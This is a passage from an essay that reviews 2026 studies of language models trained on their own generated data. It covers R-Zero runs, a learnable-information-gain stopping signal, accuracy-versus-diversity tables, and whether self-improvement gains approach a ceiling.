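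The labels still came from the solver's own majority vote, so the loop avoided a decline for at least five rounds without any outside check on its answers. This supports the suspicion that R-Zero's gains ended more because of lost variety than because of wrong labels.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest run of this kind, 15 rounds of R-Zero with the same 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, peaked in round 4, stayed roughly level for a while and began to decline in round 9. Four common warning signs, including the share of distinct phrases in the output and how random the model's choices were, gave no useful signal.

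They propose a different signal, called learnable information gain. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict than the text it was fitted to. If the fit is exact, the result is

gain = KL divergence between the two rounds + change in entropy

where the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. In the 15-round run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six before it began to fall. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest stopping once the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds.

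However, the signal can fail to show a loss of variety. Suppose half of one round's questions are algebra and half geometry, and the next round has 90% algebra. The small model gives each subject a probability of one half, so its loss is one bit per question in both rounds. The gain is zero because the KL divergence of 0.53 bits exactly cancels a 0.53-bit fall in entropy. The gain can therefore be zero either because the loop is repeating itself or because it is narrowing. Both would be reasons to stop, but they have different remedies.

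*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reports both accuracy and variety for a method in which a model learns which of its own layers or smaller modules to update when it absorbs new text. The table gives accuracy, then the number of distinct outputs among 100 samples.

| What the model selects, and its reward | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, learning new text only | 34.3%, 64 | 35.4%, 82 | 33.5%, 39 | 36.5%, 5 |
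| Layers, full reward | 35.2%, 85 | 34.3%, 85 | 37.5%, 69 | 39.1%, 33 |
| Modules, learning new text only | 27.3%, 93 | 35.1%, 100 | 6.7%, 99 | 11.0%, 63 |
| Modules, full reward | 31.4%, 96 | 36.6%, 95 | 34.3%, 76 | 27.6%, 7 |

When the model selected layers, accuracy was highest in the final round, when variety was lowest. In the third row, accuracy collapsed while nearly every output was still distinct. Watching only one of the two numbers could therefore badly mislead a developer. Variety fell in every version by round 4, and the paper recommends stopping at round 2 unless someone finds a way to keep the model exploring.

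Outside documents can also keep the problems varied and the labels accurate. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) had a question-writer work from outside texts at set levels of difficulty. A teacher that could see the relevant document wrote the answers, and a student learned to give them without seeing the document. Scores rose by an average of 10.9 points across nine reasoning benchmarks and three starting models. The better closed-loop results were about as large, but here each document adds new information, so the data processing inequality sets no fixed ceiling.

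### What the machine-checked proof adds

Experiments on small models can't show whether such loops take a system beyond what people have already written down. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude shows that AI-assisted work can do so, at least where results can be checked exactly.

It is much weaker evidence about training on synthetic data, partly because a mathematician took part. A system can also propose steps, have a checker reject the bad ones and try again without changing any of its parameters, in which case the checker improves only the search. To learn how much model-written proofs contribute to training, a developer would have to train two models with the same computing power, one with its predecessor's checked proofs and one without, and compare them on new problems.

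Board games come closer to isolating the effect of self-training. Zhao and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself without human supervision, as a model for their own approach. The rules determined who won each game, and such programs reached superhuman strength at Go through self-play. AlphaZero shows that a program trained on data it generates can surpass human players when feedback is exact and it can generate as many games as it needs. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but a mathematical system must also find problems worth solving.

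### Ceilings and slowing gains

In the experiments, gains slow down and scores often fall afterwards. *Better, Faster* (2026) compares ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model over five rounds and tests it on medical exam questions. Scores rose and then fell with STaR, which keeps the model's worked answers when they reach the right result, and with a similar method called ReST-EM. The paper suggests that the model overfitted to easy questions, which supply most of the accepted answers. With the paper's own method, which collects more hard questions, scores kept rising, but by less each round. The paper concludes that self-improvement has an upper bound.

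The R-Diverse scores show that five rounds are too few to support that conclusion. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.1 points in the first three rounds and 1.9 in the next two. These gains fit a pattern in which each round adds two-thirds as much as the last, so the total gain approaches a limit. A pattern in which round k adds an amount proportional to 1/k fits almost as well, but scores would then keep rising until they reached the maximum.

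| | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 50.7 | 52.6 | not tested |
| Each gain two-thirds of the last | 50.7 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| Gains proportional to 1/k | 50.7 | 52.7 | 65.5 |

The two patterns differ by a tenth of a point after five rounds and by more than eleven points after a hundred. There is no reason to think either would hold for a hundred rounds, but the published scores are not enough to tell them apart.

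The peaks in R-Zero aren't fixed limits either, because they moved when the setup changed. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and the 4-billion one after three. Penalising repeated questions kept performance from peaking for at least five rounds. Even with the same method and starting model, one group found almost all the gain gone by round 5, while another, using a different test, saw no decline until round 9. A limit set by the information in the starting model shouldn't depend on the question penalty or the test.

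I don't think these experiments establish a limit on how much self-training can improve a model, but they don't show sustained improvement either. The loops that were still improving when they ended had run for only five rounds or a few hundred training steps, and the 15-round loop got worse.

Model size may partly explain why gains stop. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* argues that a model of fixed size can absorb only so much structure from its own data, so a loop needs a larger model, or more computing power for each answer, as it goes on. In R-Zero, larger models peaked later, which fits that argument. But the self-training loops described here all kept the model the same size from round to round. The chess experiment by Burns and colleagues did move to a larger model at each step, although the larger models' extra ability came from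 human text.
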